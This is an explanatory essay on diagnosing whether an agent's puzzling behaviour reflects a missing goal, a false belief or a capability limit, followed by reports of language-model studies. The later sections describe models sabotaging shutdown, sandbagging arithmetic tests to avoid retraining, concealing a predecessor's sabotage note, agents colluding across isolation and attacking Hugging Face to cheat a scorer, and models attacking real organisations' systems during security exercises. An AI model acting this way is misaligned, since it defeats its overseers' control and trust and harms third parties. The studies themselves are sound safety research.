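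The test is less reliable when the driver also has a habit of ignoring ice. In Banerjee and colleagues' example, a driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice drives over the first patch but avoids the second, where the danger is greater. A driver with a strong bias drives over both and risks hitting parked cars. Higher stakes might not change the strongly biased driver's behaviour, even if that driver would recognise the ice when someone pointed it out.

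The observer should ask about the ice before the drive, while the driver is looking at a map and has nothing to plan, because asking during the drive would draw attention to it. If the driver marks the ice correctly on the map and then drives over it as if the road were clear, the driver had the information but did not use it.

The same problem arises with beliefs about what actions do. The *Lunar Lander* players who acted as if the game ran slowly may have believed that it did, or they may have known its true speed and planned with a simpler model. Giving them unlimited time to plan each action would help to distinguish these explanations. Players who were simplifying to save effort should then fly better, while players with a false belief would plan carefully but still misjudge the game's speed.

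## Weighing the explanations and deciding whether a goal is missing

An observer may model a new goal, a false belief and a capability limit for the same agent and find that each improves the fit. A flexible model can fit better than a rigid one even when the rigid one is right, so the observer can't choose between them by best fit alone. Before concluding that a goal is missing, the observer has to score the models in a way that accounts for their flexibility, and check that the scores can identify the true cause.

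### Average fit and best fit

The standard Bayesian score is the marginal likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the data before anyone has tuned its parameters. For a model M with one adjustable parameter θ, it is

P(data | M) = ∫ P(data | θ, M) × P(θ | M) dθ

The prior P(θ | M) describes how plausible each value of θ was before we saw the data. The integral averages the model's fit over all values of θ, so one value that fits well raises the average only a little if most others fit badly.

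In the two-door example, all four repairs predict that the agent opens the left door 88% of the time. Suppose the only assumption in a more flexible model is that the agent opens the left door at some fixed rate, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally plausible. At its best-fitting rate, 85%, this model has a log-likelihood of −8.45, slightly better than the repairs' −8.54. But its average likelihood over all the rates is 17! × 3! / 21! = 1/23,940, which has a logarithm of −10.08. That is about 1.5 lower than the log-likelihood of each repair, so the record is 4.7 times as probable under each repair as under the flexible model.

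For larger models the integral is often too hard to calculate, and researchers use approximations. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, use the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k ln(T) − 2 ln(L)

Here L is the likelihood at the best parameter values, k is the number of parameters and T is the number of choices. Lower scores are better. The flexible model scores 19.9 and each repair scores 17.1. Halving the difference converts it to the log-likelihood scale and gives 1.4, which is close to the exact answer.

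The marginal likelihood depends on the prior for θ. If the flexible model had allowed only rates above 50%, it would have scored −9.39 on the same behaviour, and the repairs would have made the record only 2.3 times as probable.

This matters most for a missing goal, because an agent could have so many goals. Suppose the observer's new model is "the agent wants one of 100 things not on my list", with each equally likely. If only the banana predicts the left door and the other 99 goals predict the right door, the model scores −8.54 − ln 100 = −13.1, hardly better than the −13.9 for random choice. An observer who proposes the banana as the only new candidate after seeing the agent collect bananas avoids the ln 100 penalty without justification. The penalty would be smaller if the observer already knew that agents of this kind often like bananas. It applies equally to an observer who searches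 through 100 possible false beliefs for one that fits.

### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

The four repairs still tie on marginal likelihood. But suppose the experimenter runs the swap test, and the agent opens the right door five times in a row. This result is e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as probable if the agent wants the banana or thinks its steering is reversed as it is if the agent had the fruit mixed up or cannot open the right door.

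Predicting behaviour in new conditions is a stronger test of a model than fitting existing data, because the observer cannot adjust the model to match data they have not seen. The observer should fix the parameters using the old data and write down the predictions before seeing the new data. A model fails the test if it fits each condition only with a different goal or belief.

Even predicting an agent's next choice in the same task can be too easy a test of a model. Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017), in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, compare it to forecasting that tomorrow's weather will be like today's. They simulated an agent that learned which of two symbols paid out more often. One paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates swapped after 15 trials. They then fitted two simple models to the agent's choices. One repeated a choice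 after a reward and switched after a failure. The other tended to repeat its last choice and ignored rewards.

The repetition model fitted better because the agent often repeated itself. But when the researchers ran each model from scratch, the repetition model could not find the better symbol or respond to the switch. An observer who relied on fit would have concluded that the agent did not care about rewards, even though rewards were driving its learning.

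Palminteri and colleagues therefore recommend simulating every candidate model with its fitted parameters and rejecting any that cannot reproduce the behaviour in question. They describe a study in which people categorised sequences of 2 to 16 images. A model with noise in the final choice predicted that choices would be equally variable at every sequence length, while a model with noise in the reasoning about each image predicted that variability would rise with length. People's choices did become more variable as sequences got longer, so noise in the final choice could not be the whole explanation.

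The average probability a model gives to each choice is a less useful check. For the four repairs it is 0.65, which is close to the maximum of 0.66 for any fixed rate of opening the left door, even though it sounds mediocre.

### Model recovery

Before trusting a comparison, the observer can test it on agents whose defects are known, a procedure called model recovery. The observer simulates many agents with each defect, fits every model to every agent, and counts how often the comparison selects each model. The table shows invented results for 100 simulated agents of each kind.

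| Actual defect | Missing goal wins | False state belief wins | False dynamics belief wins | Capability limit wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing goal | 90 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| False state belief | 10 | 80 | 5 | 5 |
| False dynamics belief | 45 | 5 | 45 | 5 |
| Capability limit | 5 | 6 | 6 | 83 |

Each row shows how often the comparison identifies a given defect. It identifies 90% of missing goals but only 45% of false dynamics beliefs, and it misclassifies another 45% of those beliefs as missing goals.

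An observer with a real agent knows which model won and wants to know the cause, so they need to read down a column. The missing-goal model won 150 times, and a goal was missing in 90 of those cases, or 60%. In another 30%, the agent had a false dynamics belief. The dynamics model won 60 times, and the agent had a false dynamics belief in 45 of those cases, or 75%. The comparison often misses false dynamics beliefs, but a win for the dynamics model is more reliable than a win for the missing-goal model.

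These percentages assume that all four defects are equally common. If false dynamics beliefs were three times as common as each of the others, a goal would be missing in only 90 of every 240 cases where the missing-goal model fitted best, or 38%. The most likely cause in those cases would be a false dynamics belief.

Wilson and Collins found a similar contrast when they simulated people choosing between two slot machines. Their simplest model chose at random, sometimes with a bias towards one machine. Their most complex model combined learning from rewards with a tendency to repeat choices. Model comparison identified all of the random agents but only 30% of the complex ones. Yet when the random model won, there was only a 54% chance that it had generated the data, compared with 97% when the complex model won. Agents with less noise in their choices were much easier to tell apart, so the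 simulated agents should be about as noisy as the real one.

The simulated agents should also have defects of a realistic size. *Ultrasound neuromodulation reveals distinct roles of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex*, a brain-stimulation study, checked its seven models in this way, with 7,000 simulated data sets and 49,000 fits. It left out simulated agents whose biases were close to zero, because a complex model with a tiny bias behaves like a simpler one. That is sensible for checking whether the method works at all, but the resulting table describes only agents with clear biases. An observer looking for a slight false belief should expect to mistake one model for another more often than the table shows.

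When the table shows that two causes are hard to tell apart, the observer should change the experiment, here by assigning the agent several goals, and repeat the recovery test before collecting real data.

Even a perfect table covers only the defects the observer simulated. If the real agent simply likes the left door, one of the four models will still fit best, and the table won't show that it is wrong.

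### When more than one thing is wrong

An agent can have a false belief and an unlisted goal at the same time, and then the credit each explanation gets may depend on the order in which the observer adds them. Suppose the models of one agent have these log marginal likelihoods:

| Repairs to the model | Log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|
| None | −100 |
| Belief only | −70 |
| Goal only | −75 |
| Belief and goal | −60 |

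Repairing the belief first adds 30 points, and then repairing the goal adds another 10. In the reverse order, the goal repair adds 25 points and the belief repair adds 15. The value of the belief repair therefore depends on the order, even though the agent and the data are the same.

The discrepancy arises because either repair can account for the same 15 points of misfit. One solution is to average each repair's contribution over the two orders, which gives the Shapley values from game theory: 22.5 points for the belief and 17.5 for the goal. This divides the total fairly, but it does not show which cause produced the shared 15 points. To find out, the observer could identify the episodes that both repairs explain and run a new test in those situations.

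The observer can decide whether a goal is missing by removing the new goal from the full model and checking how far the score falls, without dividing the credit between the explanations. Here the score falls by 10, so the record is about 22,000 times less probable without the new goal. The new goal is well supported among these four models, even though the false belief explains more of the misfit.

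Two causes of a poor fit can also cancel each other out. A person who wants the banana but has the fruit mixed up will usually open the right door, as the original apple model predicts. If the person opens it in 17 of 20 trials, the original model scores −8.5. Changing only the goal or only the belief lowers the score to −36.5, and changing both brings it back to −8.5. An observer would not notice a misfit until the conditions changed, and one who tried each repair separately on these trials would reject both.

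Minor habits are worth modelling too. Wilson and Collins simulated learners with a bias towards one side, then fitted models to their choices with and without a term for that bias. Including the term gave much better estimates of how fast the learners learned and how noisily they chose. A term for a preference for one door could likewise stop an observer from mistaking a habit for noise or a goal.

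### Automated search

Trying every combination of causes by hand is slow. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that builds its own model of an agent to answer a question about what the agent wants, believes or will do.

AutoToM uses a language model to read a story and extract what happened. It starts with a small model of the latest event, containing only the mental variables that seem necessary. The language model suggests possible values for each variable and estimates the probabilities that connect them, and the system then applies Bayes' rule to find the probability of each answer. It scores the model by

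U = −H − 0.02 × n

where H is the entropy of the answers, measured with natural logarithms, and n is the number of mental variables. If U is at least −0.693, AutoToM gives the most probable answer. Otherwise it adds whichever variable raises U most, such as a goal, a belief or an observation. When no variable helps, it brings in an earlier event and tries again.

In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses, and a monkey damages them without her knowledge. She then starts making a bouquet with them. AutoToM has to infer whether she believes the roses are fresh. Its first model leaves out her goal and her action, and gives each answer a probability of 50%. After the system adds both, the probability that she believes they are fresh rises to 97%, because she wants a beautiful bouquet and is using these roses.

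In tests on five sets of questions, AutoToM averaged 80.9%, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o, the language model it ran on. Models with variables chosen by hand did only slightly better, at 82.7%. AutoToM's score fell to 76.9% when it couldn't add variables, and to 78.0% when it considered every event from the start, which also used nearly twice as much text. The version of AutoToM published at the NeurIPS conference also outperformed large reasoning models and gave confidence estimates similar to people's.

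The search therefore works well for choosing among answers to a question, but it is not designed to detect a misfit, because U measures how confident the system is and not how well the model explains the behaviour. Entropy depends only on the posterior, which can put almost all its probability on one candidate even when every candidate fits badly. This happened with the two apple-loving candidates in the two-door example, where the entropy is almost zero and the search would stop at once.

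The rule can also prolong the search when the fit is already good. The four repairs explain the record equally well, so their entropy is ln 4 = 1.39, and U is well below the threshold. Adding variables would not help, because the observer needs a different experiment.

The threshold is also low. It corresponds to the entropy of a coin toss, 0.693, so with two possible answers and three mental variables, AutoToM can stop once one answer reaches a probability of about 67%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AutoToM sometimes misses a relevant variable and settles on an insufficient model. AutoToM has no variable for a capability limit or a false belief about dynamics. A version for diagnosing misfits would need variables for both, and should stop only when simulations from the model resemble the agent's behaviour.

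### How a small error can produce a strange goal

A modest error elsewhere in the model can produce an inferred reward unlike anything on the list, so a strange reward doesn't by itself show that a goal is missing. *Human irrationality* describes a short-sighted person on a grid who takes a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. An observer who assumes ordinary softmax noise will infer that the nearby reward is worth almost as much to the person as the distant one.

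Researchers disagree about how small an error in the model must be to be safely ignored. Skalse and Abate's proof, mentioned earlier, classified each inferred reward only as equivalent to the true one or not, so it could not distinguish small errors from large ones. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) instead measure the distance between rewards. They first remove differences that cannot affect how good any policy is, such as those from reward shaping, and then put both rewards on the same scale. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they are exact opposites.

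They prove that if the observer assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, the distance is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, a value they consider very large. The earlier reward-shaping example of the man who passes through a café shows how this can happen. Suppose his discount factor is 0.9 but the observer thinks it is 0.91. By the observer's calculation, a reward of −0.91Φ for walking in and Φ for walking out has no effect on behaviour, so any value of Φ fits the data. With the man's real discount factor, that reward makes a visit worth 0.9Φ − 0.91Φ = −0.01Φ. If Φ is 3, the error is negligible. If Φ is 1,000, the visit is worth −10, and the observer has attributed a strong dislike of cafés to a man who is indifferent to them.

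The same thing happens if the observer is slightly wrong about the dynamics. A bet that wins 1,000 on heads and loses 1,000 on tails is worth nothing if the coin is fair, but 20 if heads comes up 51% of the time. An observer who thinks the coin is fair could include this bet in the inferred reward without noticing any effect on behaviour.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can be even more damaging. At β = 2, an agent that values the apple 0.01 more than the banana chooses it 50.5% of the time, and one with the opposite preference chooses it 49.5% of the time, so opposite preferences produce almost the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that no model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward can rule out such cases.

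A wrong β is less serious in their analysis, because it changes the scale of the inferred rewards but not how they rank policies. That result assumes the observer knows the agent's whole policy and can rescale the rewards freely. With only a few demonstrations or a fixed list of rewards, a wrong β can still do harm, as the experiments mentioned earlier showed.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion under stronger assumptions. They too find a worst case when actions are continuous, in which a person's behaviour is arbitrarily close to the observer's model but the error in the inferred reward is enormous. But the proof requires the person to differ from the model at exactly the actions the observer recorded, which is unlikely in practice.

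For more ordinary cases, they prove that

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × D

D measures how far the person's real choice probabilities are from the model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over the situations the person encounters. It is zero when the two match. The constant c measures how sharply choice probabilities respond to changes in the reward. If a better model halves D, the limit on the squared error also halves.

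The result requires c to be above zero for every reward the observer considers. Roughly, this means if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where this condition fails, but they report that many natural biases satisfy it. In their experiments on grids and in *Lunar Lander*, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

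Even where the condition holds, the guarantee can be weak. In the two-door example with β = 2, suppose the only unknown is how much more the agent values the apple than the banana. Then 2/c is about 4.8 if the difference lies between −1 and 1, but about 11,000 if it can be anywhere between −5 and 5, because an agent with a strong preference makes nearly the same choices whether the difference is 4 or 5.

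The two sets of results are compatible. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, which rules out the freedom to choose Φ that causes the problem in the café. They also measure error by the squared distance between reward parameters. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have many best-fitting rewards, and that this distance can be misleading. Doubling every reward increases the distance without changing what the agent should do, and two opposite rewards are close together if both are tiny.

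An observer can reduce the danger by allowing only simple rewards, for example by ruling out a Φ of 1,000. Skalse and Abate suggest such a restriction, but point out that the set must still contain the true reward. A narrower set makes the observer less likely to mistake a small error about the agent's beliefs or planning for a new goal, but more likely to leave out the true goal.

Improving the model of behaviour still helps in practice. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments in which the error in the inferred reward shrank as the model became more accurate. Observers can also check a result by repeating the inference with slightly different assumptions. If a strange new goal appears at a discount factor of 0.91 but not at 0.90, the result is too sensitive to that assumption to establish that the agent has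 the goal.

### When to conclude that a goal is missing

An observer has good grounds for saying that a goal is missing when all of the following hold:

- The misfit appears in fresh data, and the observer has ruled out errors in the computation, the environment and the list of options.
- It continues when the agent demonstrably knows the relevant facts, understands what its actions do and can carry out the alternative.
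- A specific new goal, stated in advance, predicts what the agent does in changed conditions better than the other explanations, and removing it from a model that includes them makes the predictions worse.
- Model recovery shows that the comparison rarely mistakes other defects for a missing goal in agents like this one.
- The conclusion survives small changes to the assumed dynamics, discount factor and planner.

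Sometimes the first two conditions hold but no proposed goal predicts the behaviour well. The observer can then conclude that an unlisted goal is likely without identifying it. This is an argument by elimination, so its strength depends on how complete the list of alternatives is, and a habit or an unfamiliar kind of error could still be responsible.

The observer should not add a goal when another explanation passes the same tests and the goal improves nothing. If the agent goes to the apple as soon as it sees where the apple is, and continues to do so when the apple moves, a false belief about the apple's location is enough to explain the misfit. The agent may still have other goals, but this misfit gives no reason to suppose one.

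Often neither verdict will be justified. The remaining explanations may make the same predictions, the recovery table may show that the comparison can't reliably tell them apart, or every model may fail. The observer should then report an unresolved misfit and list the remaining explanations, their probabilities and the test that would separate them. Reporting only the best-fitting explanation would hide that its lead might come from the choice of priors. The observer can still rely on any prediction that all the remaining explanations share.

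Investigators may need to act before they know the cause of a poor fit. If overlooking a missing goal would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, precautions are worthwhile once the probability of a missing goal exceeds 10%. Investigators can take those precautions and still report that the cause is unknown.

### Adding goals too soon and excusing too much

Some reward can fit almost any behaviour, so it is easy to add a goal too soon. A new goal is suspect if it describes only what the agent has already done, such as "wants to open the left door 17 times". "Wants bananas" is a better candidate because it also predicts what the agent will do when the bananas move or run out, or when someone offers one in another room.

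The opposite bias is to excuse everything as confusion. Each excuse may be reasonable on its own, but the observer should consider how probable they are together. Suppose an agent does three puzzling things, and explaining each takes a separate false belief with a probability of 5%. If the beliefs are independent, the chance of all three is 1 in 8,000. An unlisted goal with a probability of 1% that explains all three actions equally well is 80 times as likely as the three beliefs together. But if a single false belief with a probability of 5% would explain all three, that belief is five times as likely as the goal.

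The direction of an agent's errors also helps to distinguish confusion from a missing goal. For any given outcome, a confused agent should make some mistakes that work against it, unless the confusion is biased towards that outcome. If the apparent mistakes keep producing the same result in different ways, and continue after each false belief is corrected, a goal becomes the better explanation. An observer who favours confusion should therefore predict which correction will end the behaviour, and one who favours a new goal should predict which change in the agent's surroundings will redirect it.

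## Finding the cause of a language model's behaviour by changing its instructions

Investigators can change the text a large language model reads, run the same situation a thousand times and compare how often a behaviour appears. They can do this even though nobody has a planning model that predicts what a language model will do from its goals and beliefs, like the one researchers had for players of the gem game. The language model usually starts each run with no memory of the last, so giving it new information in one test does not affect the next, the way it would with a person.

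However, as with instructions to people, a sentence meant only to correct a model's belief can also work as a command.

### Shutdown during an unfinished task

Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the task. Some did so in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

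A model that resists shutdown may want to keep running. This would be a missing goal if the observer had assumed the model only wanted to do what its users asked. Or the model may want to obey but think its users care more about the maths problems than about the shutdown. That would be a false state belief, because the users' wishes are part of the model's situation.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a test of these explanations on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model responded to the shutdown notice by immediately asking for the next problem. With the original instructions, it did so in 7% of runs. In the other 93%, it often tried to hand in its answers early or save its work, so not all of these runs were sabotage. When the researchers used instructions warning the model that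 a shutdown might come and that it must allow the shutdown, compliance rose to 84%. When they added that shutdown took priority over everything else, compliance reached 100%. It stayed at 100% when they told the model that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer one.

With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%. However, the last change to the instructions both settled the priority and told the model to keep asking for problems. The second part was added because the model had sometimes done nothing, mistakenly believing that this was how to accept a shutdown, and the strict measure had counted this as resistance.

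The researchers also ran a control without any conflict, using the original instructions but asking the model to shut down only after it had submitted its answers. It always complied. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of the control, and in all 500 runs of each version with clear priorities. The table gives the predictions of four explanations.

| Explanation | Unclear priority | Clear priority | Shutdown after the task |
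|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads which instruction comes first | resists | complies | complies |
| Puts finishing the task above any order | resists | resists | complies |
| Puts its own survival above any order | resists | resists | resists |
| Prefers to finish the task, but obeys clear orders | resists | complies | complies |

The results rule out the two middle rows for these models in this setting, but they don't distinguish the first row from the last. A mild wish to survive that gives way to clear orders would also fit the results, because the models were also clearly asked to shut down after the task. Google DeepMind accepts that the results don't rule out such a preference.

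The threat of replacement may not have tested this wish well, because Gemini often suspected that the situation was artificial, and a model that thinks a threat is part of a puzzle has little reason to protect itself. Gemini wondered whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge in 33% of the runs where it did not comply. It did so in 89% of the smaller number of such runs where it had received the advance warning.

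Palisade wrote its own clarified instructions and found that they did not eliminate resistance. Google DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's instructions in their own version of the test, confirmed that they worked less well than Google DeepMind's, and took this as further evidence that behaviour depends heavily on wording. That conclusion is fair, but wording that removes resistance in three models does not explain why other models resist a plain instruction up to 97% of the time.

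Schlatter and colleagues also found that models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is some evidence against the idea that the models were only unsure which instruction took priority. Developers usually train models to give the system prompt more authority, so a model that was only unsure about priority should have obeyed the instruction more often there. The models may have given more weight to the message they read later.

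### Obeying an order and reasoning about shutdown

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that a model may obey a clear order and still be reasoning instrumentally, that is, treating survival as a means to its other goals. The model may recognise that it cannot finish the task if it shuts down, but care more about following explicit instructions. The commenter thought this explained the results better than ambiguity did. Developers cannot write an instruction against every harmful act that might help with a task, and the commenter expected instrumental reasoning to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks.

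One of the investigators replied that there are two kinds of instrumental reasoning. A model may avoid shutdown because shutdown would stop it from finishing its current task, or because training has given it a general tendency to preserve itself whenever it can. The investigator thought the first kind, together with a tendency to follow instructions, was enough to explain the results. The commenter answered that the first kind was exactly the concern, because a model only has to notice that the same reasoning applies to almost any task.

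The two largely agree about what the model did but disagree about whether resisting shutdown for the sake of a task is reassuring. The control is good evidence that the model was not protecting itself for its own sake no matter what. To find out whether it had misread its instructions, investigators could stop separate runs at the shutdown notice and ask the model which instruction takes priority. If it usually said the shutdown instruction did, but usually resisted when left to continue, misreading would be a poor explanation.

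*Instrumental Choices* (2026) tested more directly whether models break rules as a means to an end. It gave models tasks in which a shortcut would help but violate a policy. Models seldom took the shortcut. Making the shortcut more useful, or essential to the task, had more effect on how often they took it than raising the stakes or adding threats to the model's existence. This suggests that the rule-breaking depends partly on what it achieves. The study found no direct evidence that models were planning coherently against their users' interests.

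### Deliberately low scores in arithmetic

A low test score can come from inability, from misunderstanding what the users want, or from a wish to fail. *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* (Kroiz, Singh et al., 2026) describes a test in which all three explanations predict failure. The researchers told a model that they wanted to see whether they could deploy it. The model then read a document saying that any model scoring above 50% in arithmetic would not be deployed and would have its knowledge of the subject removed through training.

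DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs. It can answer nearly all the questions correctly, so inability could not explain these scores. Its written reasoning suggested that it had misunderstood what the users wanted. R1 often quoted the sentence about deployment and combined it with the rule in the document. It reasoned that the users wanted a model they could deploy and that a high score would prevent this, so they must want a low score.

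The researchers tried two ways of removing this impression while leaving the threat in place. Both deleted the sentence about deployment and made the document longer, so that the rule looked less like an instruction. One version also labelled the rule as a note for developers that models should ignore. The other moved it to a list of past edits at the end of the document. A comment there said that the rule still applied, and that the developers had taken it out of the main text so that models would not see it during testing.

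R1's rate of low scores fell to 6.5% in the first version and 4.2% in the second, close to its rate when it had a reason to do well. For o3, the rate fell from 31.6% to zero. A model trying to avoid the threat would still have had a reason to fail after the edits, so misreading is a good explanation for R1's low scores, particularly as its reasoning had suggested this before the edits. However, the edits also made the threat easier to overlook or dismiss. The researchers could check for this by asking the model after each test what a high score would have led to, and counting only the runs in which it answered correctly.

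Kroiz and colleagues concluded that misreading fully explained the low scores of both models. Bronson Schoen, who had studied o3 in a similar test for *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, disagreed about o3. In Schoen's tests, o3 scored low when a high score would prevent its deployment or cause it to lose knowledge, but not when a high score had other consequences. Schoen argued that if o3 had merely taken the rule as a hint to fail, it should also have scored low in the tests with other consequences.

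One of the authors replied that the tests had opened with the sentence about deployment, and that only a threat to deployment conflicts with that sentence. If a high score would get the developers fired, for example, the model has no reason to think they want a low one. Schoen then produced results from 200 runs of each version without that sentence. Threats to deployment or knowledge still produced significantly low scores in many versions, and the other consequences still had no significant effect.

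The author accepted that these results answered the objection. They had already said they regretted claiming that misreading fully explained o3's scores, and had called the evidence for misreading in o3 "far from conclusive". They stood by their conclusion about R1.

Schoen claimed only that o3 got some of its low scores because it wanted to avoid the consequences, and the comparison between consequences supports this. The comparison does not show why o3 would want to avoid them. The model may value its deployment or knowledge for their own sake, or it may think its users would be worse off without a model that can do arithmetic. The two groups also used different documents, so o3 may have misread one more often than the other.

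### Why removing a behaviour need not reveal its cause

Schoen also warned that some combination of edits will make almost any bad behaviour disappear, so an investigator who keeps looking can always blame confusion. Developing the edits on R1 and then applying them to o3 without adjustment partly guarded against this. But even an edit chosen in advance can mislead. A thief who steals only from unattended shops will stop when a shop assistant walks in, even though the assistant's absence was not the motive.

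In a companion post, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026) call such conditions enabling factors, as opposed to motivating factors. They asked Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model, to improve an email seeking investment in a company. The company's files showed that its main client used the product for mass surveillance, which the email did not mention. Kimi disclosed this to the investors in 65% of runs.

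When the researchers removed the ethically troubling details, the rate fell to 35%. Removing any other single reason, such as legal risk or harm to investors, lowered it by about 10 percentage points at most. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several reasons together.

Changing the client's location in the instructions from Myanmar to Sweden made little difference by itself. Once the researchers had removed several other reasons to disclose the surveillance, the same change cut the disclosure rate from 19% to 3%. A factor can therefore be a cause even if removing it alone has little effect.

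The researchers changed who would receive the email and found evidence about Kimi's motive that they would not have got by just stopping the disclosures. Kimi disclosed the surveillance in 88% of runs when the email was going to the company's board, 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for a landlord. If it had mainly wanted to hold the company publicly accountable, we would expect it to have told the reporter and the regulator more often than the board. The pattern fits better with a wish to protect people who have money at stake.

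Another of their tests revealed a goal that few observers would have considered. R1 had to complete a maths evaluation and report anything suspicious. It found a note, apparently from an earlier copy of itself, saying that the copy had made the questions too easy in order to prevent an accurate assessment. R1 sometimes concealed this. The researchers concluded that R1's goal was to be consistent with what it took to be its past behaviour. They did not find this goal in the other models they studied.

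### Five principles for designing a test

Kroiz and colleagues recommend five principles, based on building more than 20 test situations:

- **The cause should be uncertain.** If a model tutoring a student refuses to reveal an answer because its instructions forbid it, there is little to investigate.
- **The behaviour should be surprising.** Developers train models to be honest, so it is not very surprising when one discloses a company's secret to investors.
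- **The users' intent should be clear.** The original shutdown test fails here because it does not say whether the task or the shutdown comes first.
- **The situation should not hint at the behaviour.** In one test, a note both urged the model to leave a file out of its report and gave it a reason to do so. If the model then omits the file, it may just be following the suggestion.
- **The situation should be realistic.** In a guessing game whose code reveals where the answer is, a model may think that finding the answer this way is part of the puzzle.

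The first two principles make a test good practice for investigators. The other three matter more to an observer trying to explain a misfit, because they rule out competing explanations.

Hints also complicate comparisons between models. Suppose a model resists shutdown less often after developers change its training. *Propensity Inference* (2026) points out that a test built to produce shutdown resistance may exploit a general weakness, since a suitable situation could push models into almost any behaviour. The new training may therefore have made the model harder to manipulate without changing how much it values its survival.

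Kroiz and colleagues suggest that if clarifying the instructions removes a behaviour, ambiguity probably caused it. But a clear instruction can also override a weak goal that would affect the model's behaviour if the instructions left the choice open. Tests for weak goals should therefore include situations where the users have no preference between two options, so that the model can choose either without disobeying.

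Realism is hard to check. In the email test, Kimi behaved almost the same whether or not it mentioned that it might be in a test. This could mean that its suspicions did not affect its behaviour, or that it always suspected a test and only sometimes wrote this down.

### An attack that the agents knew was out of bounds

Investigators of real incidents cannot design the situation, and sometimes they cannot rerun it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether AI agents could break into practice programs when about 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), carried out for the independent evaluator METR, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

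The agents had instructions to break into each program through one particular flaw. The test's designers estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the programs. The investigators concluded that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. While looking, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and many began working together.

The agents' attack on Hugging Face did not result from a misunderstanding of the limits of their task. They often wrote that their behaviour was unintended, and the investigators found no case where an agent decided that the attack was a legitimate part of the task. A few hesitated on ethical grounds, but this rarely stopped them.

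A false belief helped determine the agents' target. They had already worked out the secret codes that would earn them a passing score, but they did not simply submit them because they thought an automated scorer would read their records and reject any code obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had no such check. The agents hoped Hugging Face would have information about the scorer. Of 100 agents that joined when recruitment peaked, 97 cited access to the scorer or information about it as a reason, and 21 mentioned helping other agents.

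The false belief explains why the agents wanted this information, but not why they were willing to break the rules to get it. If they had known that nobody would check, they could have cheated by submitting the codes, with no need to attack anyone. Correcting the belief might have prevented the attack without making the agents more willing to follow their instructions.

The investigators drew these conclusions from records and ran no experiments on the main model. OpenAI had restricted access to it, so they could not change what it believed and watch what it did next. They also relied on AI systems to classify the agents' motives and did not have time to check the results carefully. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. Some may therefore have treated other agents' requests as instructions, but the investigators did not explore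 this possibility.

### Rerunning an incident with different evidence

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes similar incidents, in which Claude models gained access to the systems of three organisations during security exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. Anthropic at first thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It was able to rerun the models, and the results changed its explanation.

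In September, Anthropic revised this account and said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote. Its researchers had edited the evidence at a chosen point in the record of each incident and run the model from there many times.

Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target in its exercise. In reruns without edits, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. A registration record showing that the company had existed for years left the rate almost unchanged at 67%, which is unsurprising because the model had already recognised that the company was real. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and almost all the remaining actions were reading pages or data. A direct prohibition in the user's message reduced the rate to zero.

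These results suggest that the attack depended on the model's false belief that it had permission, not on a false belief about whether the company was real. The model questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns, but when the researchers asked who had authorised it, it always admitted that it did not have permission. However, the notice and the prohibition gave the model a reason to stop as well as information, so some of their effect may have come from the model obeying a new order.

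Claude Mythos 5 responded differently. It had published a harmful software package on a public site while repeatedly writing that the site was simulated. The researchers reran the episode from the point where it committed to this plan, with and without added evidence that the site was real. The evidence raised the share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of reruns.

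The model could recognise evidence that the systems were real. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, only about 1% of the model's actions were followed by clear recognition of such evidence.

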